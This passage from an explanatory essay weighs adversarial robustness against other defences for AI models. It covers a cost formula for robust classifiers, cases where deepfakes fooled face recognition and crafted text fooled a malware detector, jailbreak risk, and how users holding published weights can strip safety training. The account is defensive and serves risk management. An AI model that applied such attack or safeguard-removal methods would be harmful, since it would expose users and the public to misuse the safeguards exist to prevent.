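Some of these remedies leave the model as vulnerable as before. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that this is acceptable for most companies. Like Goodfellow, they weigh a robust classifier's extra mistakes on normal inputs against how often attackers turn up. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model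 is better when

z < A × p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. This comparison leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the robust model.

The answer changes a great deal if mistakes under attack do more harm than ordinary ones. If they do ten times as much harm, then by the same equation the robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. The optimised attack in the worked example does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, but only ten people in a billion send it, so the acceptable loss is less than 0.01 of a point. If 1,000 people in a billion send it, the limit rises to about 0.9 of a point.

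Raff and colleagues therefore recommend that most companies make attacks harder through system design. A company can require a payment card, add rules written by people, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. In one of their cases, a Chinese tax office used face recognition to approve invoices, and criminals fooled it with stolen photographs and deepfakes and took $77 million. A better face-recognition model might have helped, but registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have removed the need to rely on the model.

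They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on p. This works for a company worried about attacks in one input out of 100. But for the chatbot in the worked example, finding no attacks in 3,000 checks would still leave an upper limit of about 0.1%, or a million conversations a week.

In 2024, Microsoft similarly advised companies to assume that any language model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage. This advice suits an agent with access to a customer's files, because the company can restrict what the agent reads and does. It offers less protection when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, because permission settings can't stop someone from using what they have already read.

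Raff and colleagues accept that some organisations need robust models, including governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect attacking the model to become the easiest option eventually if defenders improve only their other security. In one of their cases, researchers fooled a commercial malware detector by adding text that the product treated as a sign of safe files. Anyone could install the product at home and study it, so robust methods were among the few remedies.

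This problem is most extreme for developers who publish a model's weights. They lose control of accounts and filters, and they cannot withdraw the model after a bad discovery. Even if they retrain it, old attacks still work on the copies people have kept. A company that hosts the model can add safeguards, but only for its own customers. Even if the model resisted every jailbreak, a user with the weights could undo its safety training, as Thompson and Sklar did to build their attack. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer has to decide before release whether the model should have them and whether to publish the weights at all.

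### The case for each priority

The best argument for fixing frequent failures first is that developers know much more about them. OpenAI's forecasts of common misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, while estimates of harm from a rare attack can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. In the earlier example, the optimised attack ranked first when experts gave it a 10% chance of doing a million units of harm. With a 0.1% chance, it would rank last, at just under 10,000 units a week. Few experts could reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so a developer who always puts the worst case first may be relying mostly on a guess.

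A frequent kind of failure can also include severe cases. Suppose ten of the example's 10,000 ordinary failures a week were replies that pushed a suicidal person towards self-harm, and each did 10,000 units of damage. They would add 100,000 units and put ordinary failures at the top of the table. Before ranking failures, developers should separate these conversations from those that only wasted the user's time, because "ordinary" describes only what the user intended.

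People who would fix the most severe failures first can reply that frequent failures are the easiest to correct later. Users complain, examples accumulate in the logs, and the developer can release a fix the following week. But a developer may learn of a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon only after people have died. Past frequency also predicts attacks poorly, because a single post can multiply attempts by 100 and the most capable attackers avoid leaving records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want companies to treat any reported jailbreak as urgent, and are particularly concerned about universal ones.

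Leading developers already put severity first for some risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its members set capability thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold and could enable serious harm without extra safeguards, the developer must add them, regardless of how many people have tried to misuse the model. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for catastrophic risks based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, developers identify and analyse such risks, then decide whether they are acceptable.

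A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping a short list of irreversible harms, setting a maximum acceptable risk for each, and ranking everything else by the harm removed for the cost. The list has to stay short, or every team will try to add its own problem. In the worked example, the developer would first put a filter on the 1% of conversations that touch on the dangerous subject, losing 1,000 units a week to mistaken refusals. Plain misuse would usually come next, then ordinary failures, though any ordinary failure that threatens someone's life or that an engineer can fix in a day would be handled sooner.
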